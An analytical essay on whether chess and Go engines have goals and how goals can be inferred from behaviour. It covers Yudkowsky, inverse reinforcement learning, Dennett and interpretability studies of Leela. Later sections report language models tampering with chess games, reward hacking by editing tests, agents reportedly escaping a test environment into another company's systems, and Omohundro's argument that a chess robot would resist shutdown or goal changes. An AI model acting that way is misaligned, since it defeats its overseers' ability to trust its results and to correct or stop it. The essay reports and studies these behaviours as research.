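A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict how the game will end without being able to predict the opponent's next move. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a blog post from October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict any single move, but it does let him predict that the final position will be a win for Kasparov.

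His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that the car will end up at the airport, even though he can't predict any of the turns. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town. To make it, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

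In both examples, the forecast depends on knowing the goal in advance. Someone who wants to find out an engine's goal has to infer it from what the engine does.

### Surprises from strong and weak players

A reader objected under the post that nobody can predict a pinball's path either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. Another reader answered that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go. Probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out who will win unless one also knows that he is trying to win.

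Yudkowsky had written about this difference the day before, in *Expected Creative Surprises*. The summary in *Seq rerun expected creative surprises* describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI alignment, illustrates the idea with Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your expected results can differ only because you cannot work out where every sequence of moves leads.

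A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you considered unlikely, it has rated that move above the one you thought best, so your position is probably worse than you believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad move from the bottom of your list. If Deep Blue really picked its odd rook move of 1997 at random, it chose that move as RandomBlue would have, and anyone who took it for deep insight was wrong to interpret it as a normal Deep Blue move.

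Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, because anyone who could would be just as smart. The makers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, he writes, could predict only that their programs would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the necessary qualification that the predictor has no help from a machine, since anyone with a copy of an engine can run it to find its moves. Even without that help, a person's guesses can often be right. AlphaGo Zero's self-play network chose the same moves as professionals about half the time.

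A third reader of Yudkowsky's post saw nothing strange in this and compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are there. Conversely, the reader pointed out, when a result stays the same while the actions behind it change with circumstances, you can tell that something is controlling the result, even if you cannot see inside it. Arbital similarly suggests that if a short description covers the consequences of an agent's past actions, those consequences may be its goal.

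A game engine's goal is easy to identify from its results. AlphaZero's 1,000 games against Stockfish differ from one another in nearly every move, but it won 155 and lost six. Someone who knew nothing about its training and understood none of its moves could guess from this record that its goal was to win.

### AlphaGo as a time machine

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a March 2016 essay on AlphaGo, written after its second win against Lee Sedol. In his terms, AlphaGo's disregard for the margin of victory showed an *unforeseen maximum*, because the best way to win did not include the early lead in territory that people had expected.

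Yudkowsky also credited AlphaGo with *instrumental efficiency*, meaning that people could not predict its mistakes. If you think X is the best move and an efficient player chooses Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or Y was better. An efficient player can still make mistakes. Yudkowsky compared it to the stock market, where prices often turn out to have been wrong, but hardly anyone can tell in advance whether they are too high or too low.

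He suggested thinking of such a player as a time machine that checks the future after every possible move and outputs one that leads to a win. A person forecasting a modern chess engine's next move should give the same probabilities as for the time machine. This was not true of early engines. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts an engine from 1985, which might move its queen more often than winning required, with one from 2015. "It likes to move its queen" helps to predict the old engine. No description of that kind helps an unaided person to predict the new one, and the only explanation left is that the move probably leads to a win. (The metaphor exaggerates what an engine can do, since a time machine could also read off the key to any cipher.)

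Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He advised predicting its behaviour by asking which action leads to the most paperclips, instead of picturing a mind with moods and sympathies. He expected baffling behaviour from both systems, even though AlphaGo has the goal its makers intended and the paperclip maximiser has an alien one. He took both goals as given rather than inferring them from behaviour, and used AlphaGo's moves to illustrate what skilful pursuit of a known goal can look like. He also considered whether AlphaGo had been hiding its strength, since its games looked level for so long, but thought it probably had not. It had trained against itself, so it played as if Lee were another AlphaGo, and it probably had no model of people.

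The rule for reading surprising moves cannot be used to test which goal a player has. Suppose an onlooker believes that AlphaGo is trying to lose as skilfully as possible. He can treat each puzzling move as a step towards defeat that he is not clever enough to follow, just as Yudkowsky treats it as a step towards victory. The moves will never force him to change his mind, but he should change it when Lee resigns.

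### The correction after game 4

Soon after Yudkowsky posted his essay, AlphaGo collapsed and lost the fourth game. He added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He also proposed the name *Kasparov Window* for the stage at which a machine plays partly above human level but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit. He wrote that this window might be wider than he had thought.

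An odd-looking move deserves less trust the more common bugs are. Suppose that before game 4 an onlooker put the odds that AlphaGo's play was sound at 99 to 1. Suppose 1% of AlphaGo's moves look terrible when its play is sound, and half do when it is malfunctioning. After one terrible-looking move, the odds that its play is sound fall to about 2 to 1. After two in a row, the odds are about 25 to 1 that it is malfunctioning. An onlooker who still deferred to AlphaGo halfway through moves 87 to 101 would have had to believe that it almost never malfunctions.

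The claim of instrumental efficiency has not held up in Go. Years after engines surpassed the best professionals, an amateur who knows the ring attack can predict that KataGo will misjudge its group. Yudkowsky maintained that the claim still applied to chess "without amendment", which is reasonable for a person without a computer. But AlphaZero exploited weaknesses in Stockfish 8 that people had been unable to see, so an engine can be efficient relative to a grandmaster but not to a better engine.

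The unforeseen maximum holds up much better, because it requires only that the best way to win can lack something people associate with winning, not that play be flawless. SAI's results support this, since it won fewer games when it played for a larger margin.

Yudkowsky had also suspected that Lee was falling steadily behind in games that looked even. AlphaGo's estimates in game 2 fit this suspicion, but the same kind of estimate proved badly wrong in game 4. Yudkowsky later conceded that close-looking games might be a quirk of the search method.

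### Many goals fit the same moves

*Inverse* reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that even when a player is known to be perfect, its behaviour doesn't determine its reward, because the same behaviour is optimal for a large set of rewards. They called this *degeneracy*.

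The simplest reward that fits any player's moves is zero for everything, because every player is then optimal, including one that resigns on move 1. A reward of 1 for each move the player makes and 0 for every other move also fits. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0 instead of +1 and −1 leaves the best moves unchanged. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out zero. They presented this as a natural heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to find the true reward.

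Watching the same player in different circumstances is a better remedy, because two goals that lead to the same choice in one case can lead to different choices in another. In DeepMind's example, one line has a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points and the other has an 80% chance of winning by 20. We again assume that each line loses by 20 points when it fails. A player that wants to win takes the safe line, and so does a timid player that only wants to avoid a crushing defeat. If komi changes by five points to the player's disadvantage, the safe line leads to a narrow loss even when it goes to plan, so the player that wants to win switches to the ambitious line. The timid player stays with the safe line, because the risk of a crushing defeat is still 1% there and 20% on the ambitious line.

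Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out when this kind of comparison succeeds for players that favor better actions but don't always choose them. It can resolve the ambiguity if the same reward guides the player in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which set how much weight the player gives to later rewards.

All these methods assume that the player is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split a player into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the player's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

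p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour.

Consider a position with two legal moves. Move A wins, move B loses, and the player chooses A. At least four explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
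| Chooses the move with the highest reward | +1 for winning, −1 for losing | A good player that wants to win |
| Chooses the move with the lowest reward | −1 for winning, +1 for losing | A hopeless player that wants to lose |
| Always plays A | 0 for everything | A player that wants nothing |
| Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for playing A, 0 for playing B | A player that just wants to play A |

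More observations do not help, because all four explanations can be extended to every position in chess and still agree on every move. The explanation that the player wants to lose still fits because it also assumes the player treats every reward as its opposite, and the two faults cancel out. If −p is the planner with that second fault, then −p(−R) = p(R). This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell described, because seeing the player in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

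Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the hopeless player that wants to lose is needlessly complicated, which is why most people would reject it. They measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The hopeless player's program is almost as short as the good player's, because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The programs for the two players in the last rows of the table are close to the shortest possible, since they take the behaviour as given and add almost nothing.

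For a human, the sensible explanation is probably longer than these empty ones. It would have to include such details as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. So choosing the simplest explanation may mean choosing an empty one. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language and because Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about human complexity as a conjecture.

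People routinely infer one another's goals, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

An engine's published code shows much of what an observer would otherwise have to assume about its planner. For example, the argument that KataGo was mistaken about its rings assumed that more search makes a planner better at reaching its goal. This would be a guess for an unknown creature, but KataGo's search procedure gives good reason to believe it. Even the empty explanation that a tablebase has a planner but no goal moves the goal of winning into the planner, because a short program that reproduces the tablebase's moves has to work backwards from checkmate.

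### What ten wins can show

Once we assume that a player is reasonably competent, Bayes' theorem shows how much its moves and results reveal:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | trying to win) / P(evidence | trying to do something else)

The figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumption that a player trying to win succeeds in 95% of its games, and that a player with an unrelated goal wins half of its games by accident.

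| Evidence | Probability if trying to win | Probability if trying to do something else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move that baffles experts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One win | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| One loss | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Ten wins in ten games | 0.60 | 0.001 | 613 |

The weak form of the inference from strange methods to strange goals requires that a baffling move be more likely from a player with a strange goal than from one with a familiar goal. Yudkowsky's account of AlphaGo gives a reason to doubt this. If highly skilled players choose moves that people cannot follow whatever their goal, then among such players a baffling move should be about equally likely with either kind of goal. If it is exactly as likely with both, baffling moves do not change the odds that the goal is strange, however many there are.

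Ten wins multiply the odds that the player wants to win by about 600. An observer who initially thought there was only a 1% chance of this would end up at 6 to 1 in favour. But nine wins and one loss multiply the odds by only 32.

With the same figures, AlphaGo's 4–1 result against Lee Sedol gives a ratio of 1.3, which is almost no evidence. But those figures assume that a player with some other goal would win half its games, which is absurd against Lee. If a player trying to win would beat him 80% of the time and one with another goal 1% of the time, the same five games favour "trying to win" by about 8 million to 1, because wins are more informative when they are hard to get by accident.

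Win-loss results are much less informative about goals that usually lead to winning anyway. Against its weaker opponent, SAI won 97.2% of its games when it played only to win and 90.7% when it also tried to run up the score. Ten straight wins would favour the first goal by just 2 to 1. The margins would distinguish the two goals far sooner, since they were almost five times as large when SAI also tried to run up the score. Moves can also help if the best move differs between the two goals, as with AlphaGo's slack moves.

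### Goals that agree on everything observed

Suppose the rival goal is to win in the settings where people have tested the player, and to do something else in all other settings. Every game played so far is as likely under this goal as under the plain goal of winning, so the likelihood ratio is 1 after ten games and still 1 after ten million. An observer therefore has no reason to change their initial odds between the two goals, however many of these games they have seen.

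Playing an engine in a new setting can change which goals fit its moves. Such games exposed KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. That was a failure of skill, but a goal that applies only in certain settings could have stayed hidden just as long. Testing cannot cover every setting, so some goals of this kind will always fit the moves observed.

Knowing how a player works rules out many goals that would fit its moves. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff as saying that we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design". AlphaGo's networks took in the board position and nothing about the opponent's identity, so AlphaGo could not have had the goal of winning only against humans, or only while DeepMind was watching. An observer with only the game records could not rule out either goal.

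Inspection is less conclusive about conditions that appear on the board. The code makes the search favour positions with a high estimated chance of winning, but the estimate comes from millions of weights that no one wrote by hand. A network could in principle have learned to give a wrong estimate whenever some rare pattern of stones appears, and neither the code nor games without that pattern would reveal it.

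## Does a chess engine want to win?

Game engines are evidence about strange goals only if engines have goals at all. A sceptic can accept every fact about move 37 and still deny that AlphaGo used unhuman methods to serve an intended goal, on the grounds that a program that calculates moves has no goals. Defining a goal as the result towards which a system steers avoids the question of what, if anything, the program feels, but it doesn't settle how far the steering extends. Stockfish, for example, steers a game towards checkmate but does nothing to stop its opponent from closing the laptop.

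### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. In principle, the opponent could trace the electricity through the machine, which Dennett called taking the *physical stance*. An opponent who knew the program could take the *design stance* and work through its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. Neither method worked in practice for the best programs of 1971, even for their own designers. The opponent could still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information about the position, and then working out the most rational move.

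Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition of an intentional system requires only that treating the computer as if it had them helps to explain and predict what it does. We would make the same predictions if we spoke of stored information and goal specifications instead. He added that a player may refuse to treat the machine this way, but will then lose to it.

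Dennett sets a low bar for intentional systems. As the philosopher Stephen Stich reads him in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as one if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett himself called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because the computer does nothing but play chess. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay about his work, quotes a statement of his view in which belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can discern only by predicting behavior in this way.

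Dennett noted that using the intentional stance to predict a computer's move can fail when the computer is better than the predictor at finding the best move. People usually can't predict a modern engine's moves this way, but the stance still predicts who will win, as in Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov and Mr. G. The stance also fails where an engine's design has a flaw, as when the Go engine KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones.

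### Goals on the board and off it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses Stockfish to explain goal-oriented behaviour, which it describes as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the system has humanlike desires and emotions. Stockfish fits this description because it pursues a fixed objective with flexible tactics. It doesn't go easy on opponents out of fairness or mercy, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another.

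A chess engine wants to win in a purely behavioural sense. As with a thermostat, the evidence is that it reaches the same result despite changing obstacles.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the example. It agrees that an engine optimises winning, or some proxy for it, if we consider only legal moves. But it argues that many utility functions (rules that assign a value to every outcome) look like "trying to win" on the board, and only a few still do when extended to the world outside the game. Training never rewards a chess program for anything it does off the board, so training has no tendency to produce one of those few. Any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would use capacity that could have helped find better moves.

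The author lists things that a player who wanted to win might do and an engine doesn't, such as protesting at an illegal move, frustrating a human opponent, setting traps for weak players or seeking out more games. Some of these are poor tests of wanting to win. Training against an equal gives a program no reason to set traps for weak players, and looking for more games doesn't help win the current one. Frustrating an opponent is a better test, since human players do gain from it.

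A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied that nobody he had spoken with there thinks a chess engine would become dangerous if people optimised it enough. He said the example was meant to show that a program can pursue one result through a very long game better than people can. In his view, chess engines are safe because their range of actions is tiny, so anyone could generate all the outputs in advance and check that none is harmful.

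*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) uses only 1,968 codes to cover every move a chess piece can make from one square to another. None of these moves can hurt anyone, however cleverly a program chooses among them.

The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs. A language model can produce almost any text, but if someone trained one to play good chess, the author doesn't expect it would acquire a general desire to win, because that training would not reward one. The author also complained that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it. That is a little unfair, since *The Problem* does explain what it means by goal-oriented behaviour, although the explanation refers to changing "the world" and Stockfish changes only a game.

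Both sides accept the same facts about Stockfish but disagree about whether the word "goal" should imply predictions about situations outside chess. The narrower sense, which implies none, is enough to test the inference from strange methods to strange goals. An engine with an alien goal in this sense would steer towards some result on the board other than winning, so its indifference to the laptop lid is irrelevant. The post has a stronger argument against the further idea that a more general system would pursue its aim everywhere as relentlessly as Stockfish does in chess, because a program that can only make chess moves provides almost no evidence about that.

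### What if the winning condition changes?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a test that takes place entirely on the board. His post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two perfect players of noughts and crosses. One applies minimax search to the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that getting three in a row loses. The searching player still plays perfectly because it works out its moves from the new rules, while the player with the table keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

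Shah concludes that when we say an agent has a goal, we are predicting how it will behave in new circumstances. By this test, a chess tablebase has no goal of its own, although it never makes a mistake. One commenter suggested that creating the table involved a goal. Shah agreed, and added that such a goal need not be inside the system.

AlphaZero falls somewhere between the two players. Its search takes the score of a finished game from the rules, and a programmer could easily reverse that score. But its network would still predict winners under the old rules. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches finished positions, the altered engine would presumably play to get checkmated. Earlier on, it would still play for the kinds of advantage that used to lead to a win. It would need retraining to pursue the new result throughout the game.

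*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes an experiment similar to Shah's. The researchers trained a network that doesn't use search to imitate Stockfish's choices in more than 500 million positions from ordinary chess. They then entered it in tournaments of two variants that were not in its training data. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, but the goal is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture all of White's pieces to win.

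The network competed against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish and came third out of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Stockfish could not play Horde, because Black's aim there is not checkmate, so the researchers replaced it with Fairy-Stockfish, a related program that has the rules of many variants built in. A searching engine therefore also needs someone to program the new goal, but once it has the new rules, it can pursue that goal without learning from millions of example moves.

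The network won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but according to its results table, 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the network learned, as Black, that capturing is advantageous. However, its training included no Horde games, and capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess too, so its wins as Black may show only that this habit happened to suit the new goal.

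A poor result in Horde would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a lack of skill, a lack of the new goal, or both. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the strong network built by Ruoss and colleagues drops from a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. The goal is the same in both games, so such a drop has to come from a loss of skill.

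### Networks that move without searching

The network built by Ruoss and colleagues estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It learned from 15.3 billion such estimates by Stockfish 16. Without looking through future positions, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

Yet it sometimes failed to finish games it had completely won. In the training data, every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, no matter how many moves it took. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Its training had given the quicker mate no higher value, and because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it might have abandoned the slower mate on the next turn as well. Some such games ended in draws or even losses. To address this, the researchers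 consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had estimates above 99%.

MIRI's description of an engine that relentlessly pursues victory therefore fits Stockfish better than it fits this network. The network is very good at estimating who will win, but it has nothing that keeps it moving towards the end of the game.

Search also makes engines much stronger. These ratings come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held among the programs:

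| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 passes of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search would score about 93% against its own value network.

A network that moves without an external search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). This transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move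 because it leads to this mate, its activations for h4 should affect the choice.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the network's processing of the original. The square of the player's following move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced support for the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, produced a fall to only about 37%.

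They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had at least as large an effect as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the later move's square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

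The first two experiments go further than a probe can, because they show that the network *uses* the information. But the puzzles were hard ones with a single best line, and the network had solved them all, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. (The experiments used a version that sees only the current position. Leela's original network also receives earlier ones, contrary to the LessWrong post's claim that a chess program doesn't know its positions come from the same game.)

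In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh half-move, although the probe was not very accurate at that depth. The network also seemed to consider more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, it often switched to the alternative. How much a future move mattered depended strongly on the type of position.

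The network may find a winning line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the last one. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was better after the winning move than after the move it chose.

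Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a more general set, the same change also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer. The change therefore seems to correct a general bias against risky moves, as well as recover solutions the network had already found.

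*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which another Leela network could checkmate in one move with its queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different check 35.8%. The paper traces the checkmate's lower probability to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations around a pawn on g2.

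A network that passes up checkmate for the sake of safety could be said to have a goal its makers did not intend, but the training objective did not favour this choice. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on their puzzles, the winning move received 93% of the visits on average, so training would have pushed the network towards that move if such positions had come up. Safe play is a proxy for winning, and the network relies on it too much in these positions. As with KataGo's rings, search can correct the error, and for a mate in one it only has to try the move once.

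The claim that an engine steers towards winning is therefore better supported for the whole engine than for its policy network alone. AlphaGo chose move 37 using search, so the weaknesses of networks without search do little to undermine that example.

### The chess robot that resists being unplugged

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, has long used a chess robot to argue that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to harm. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), published on his website, warns that even a chess robot will resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot that aims to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then play no chess. This reason doesn't depend on the robot fearing death. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew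 followed the argument easily, but that some members of his audiences stood up and screamed at him.

By the same reasoning, the robot would resist a change to its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess.

For the argument to work, Omohundro's robot needs more than a goal. It must also represent the world well enough to connect the plug with its future chess, and be able to do something about the plug. Stockfish has neither ability. The robot's goal is also broader than an engine's, because it covers all the chess the robot could play in future. AlphaZero's objective covers only the result of the game in progress, which isn't affected if someone switches AlphaZero off before the next game.

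Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, objects that the behaviour Omohundro predicts is impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program's goal is meaningful only within the search space its designers defined it for, and that more computing power will not take the program outside that space. This is right about Stockfish, which would search only chess positions even on an infinitely fast computer. But it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument about a robot that can already do more than make chess moves. The essay then raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

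Language models that can operate a computer have a wider range of actions than a chess engine. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Its researchers told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. The models had practically no chance of winning by ordinary play, but they could try to tamper with the game.

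OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% of its games and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A later version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 also often tampered without that hint.

It is debatable whether these models had the wrong goal. They were told to win, and a model that altered the game was arguably pursuing that goal by a method the researchers would not have accepted from a chess player. The researchers presumably meant "win by playing chess", in which case the model was pursuing something that only resembled the intended result. *Chess bots do not have goals* doubts that a language model can acquire a lasting desire to win. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the models were carrying out an instruction for a single task.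 It also doesn't test Omohundro's prediction, since nobody was trying to switch the models off.

Stockfish pursues victory more consistently than any of these models, yet it does not tamper with the game, because its search considers only legal moves. For a chess engine, "win" and "win without cheating" are therefore the same goal, so its designers never had to specify that it shouldn't cheat. An explicit goal is harmless in a chess engine partly because the engine can pursue it only by making moves.

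## What changes when the goal cannot be written down?

The designers of a chess engine can state its whole goal as winning the game. A company that trains a language model to repair software wants the program to work, but it also wants the model to leave other people's files alone, stay within its permissions and admit when it has failed. Nobody has written a formula for all of that, so developers rely on scores that stand in for it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, then a program, a person or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

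AlphaGo's self-play was also reinforcement learning. The differences are how closely the score matches the aim and how much the rest of the set-up helps.

| | Board games | Computer-checked proofs | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | The aim itself | The aim itself, if the formal statement is the right one | Something that usually goes with the aim |
| Errors in the score | None | Almost none | Common enough to exploit |
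| Later use compared with training | The same game | New problems under the same rules of logic | New users, files, websites and tools |
| What the system can consult while it works | The rules | The proof checker | Tests and other partial checks |

### What kept the goal in place

In Go, winning means finishing with more points than the opponent. A model that writes software typically earns its reward when the program passes a set of tests, but passing is only a sign that the program works. A model can also pass by editing the tests, or by writing a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) studied it in four controlled environments and found that language models learn such shortcuts, which standard performance monitoring can easily miss.

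Models have resorted to hacking to get a score. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's report on AI agents that cheat (2026). In the Palisade experiment, OpenAI's o3 was told to beat Stockfish and hacked the game in 88% of its runs (Ward, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, 2026).

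Mistakes in the score make this worse. Suppose that a model can solve a programming task honestly 30% of the time, and that a shortcut which merely fools the tests passes 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for passing, the honest method earns 0.3 on average and the shortcut 0.9. Now add a reviewer who catches a fraction d of the successful shortcuts and cancels their reward. The shortcut earns

0.9 × (1 − d)

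and it remains the better choice until the reviewer catches more than two thirds of them. (The figures are invented.) If the tests could not be fooled, the shortcut would earn nothing and training would discourage it from the start.

Training can correct KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones because the final count exposes them. But when a model fools its tests, the tests don't expose the problem, and more training makes the model better at fooling them.

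Games also give an engine plenty of practice at the task it will face later. AlphaZero trained on the same board and under the same rules as in its matches. Even with that match, self-play can leave blind spots like KataGo's. A language model trains on a limited set of tasks, and people then use it in situations its training may not have covered, such as when they give it access to their email.

During a game, an engine's search can also reach a finished position and use the true result, which overrides anything the network has learned wrong. A coding agent can run the tests before submitting its work, which helps a great deal with ordinary bugs. But if the tests are a poor guide to what the user wanted, running them more often won't reveal the problem. The agent could ask the user, who may not notice it either.

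### A surprising answer that anyone can check

Mathematics comes closest to the conditions of a board game, because checking a proof or counterexample can be far easier than finding it. In July 2026 Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic, helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. Such a map takes, say, three numbers and returns three others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which the map stretches small volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible as a whole, so two different inputs can never produce the same output.

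The counterexample fits in three lines:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), as one can see at a glance. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the three outputs are

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

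Two inputs have the same output, so the map is not reversible and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. (It remains open in two.)

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that the verification is extremely quick but that the map, presented this way, looks like a "massive miracle". For a map of this degree, as many as 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians have since explained most of the construction geometrically, though Tao says he has no fully satisfying explanation for a step near the end.

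In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle on the day it was announced. They report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, when announcing the map, credited a colleague with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map.

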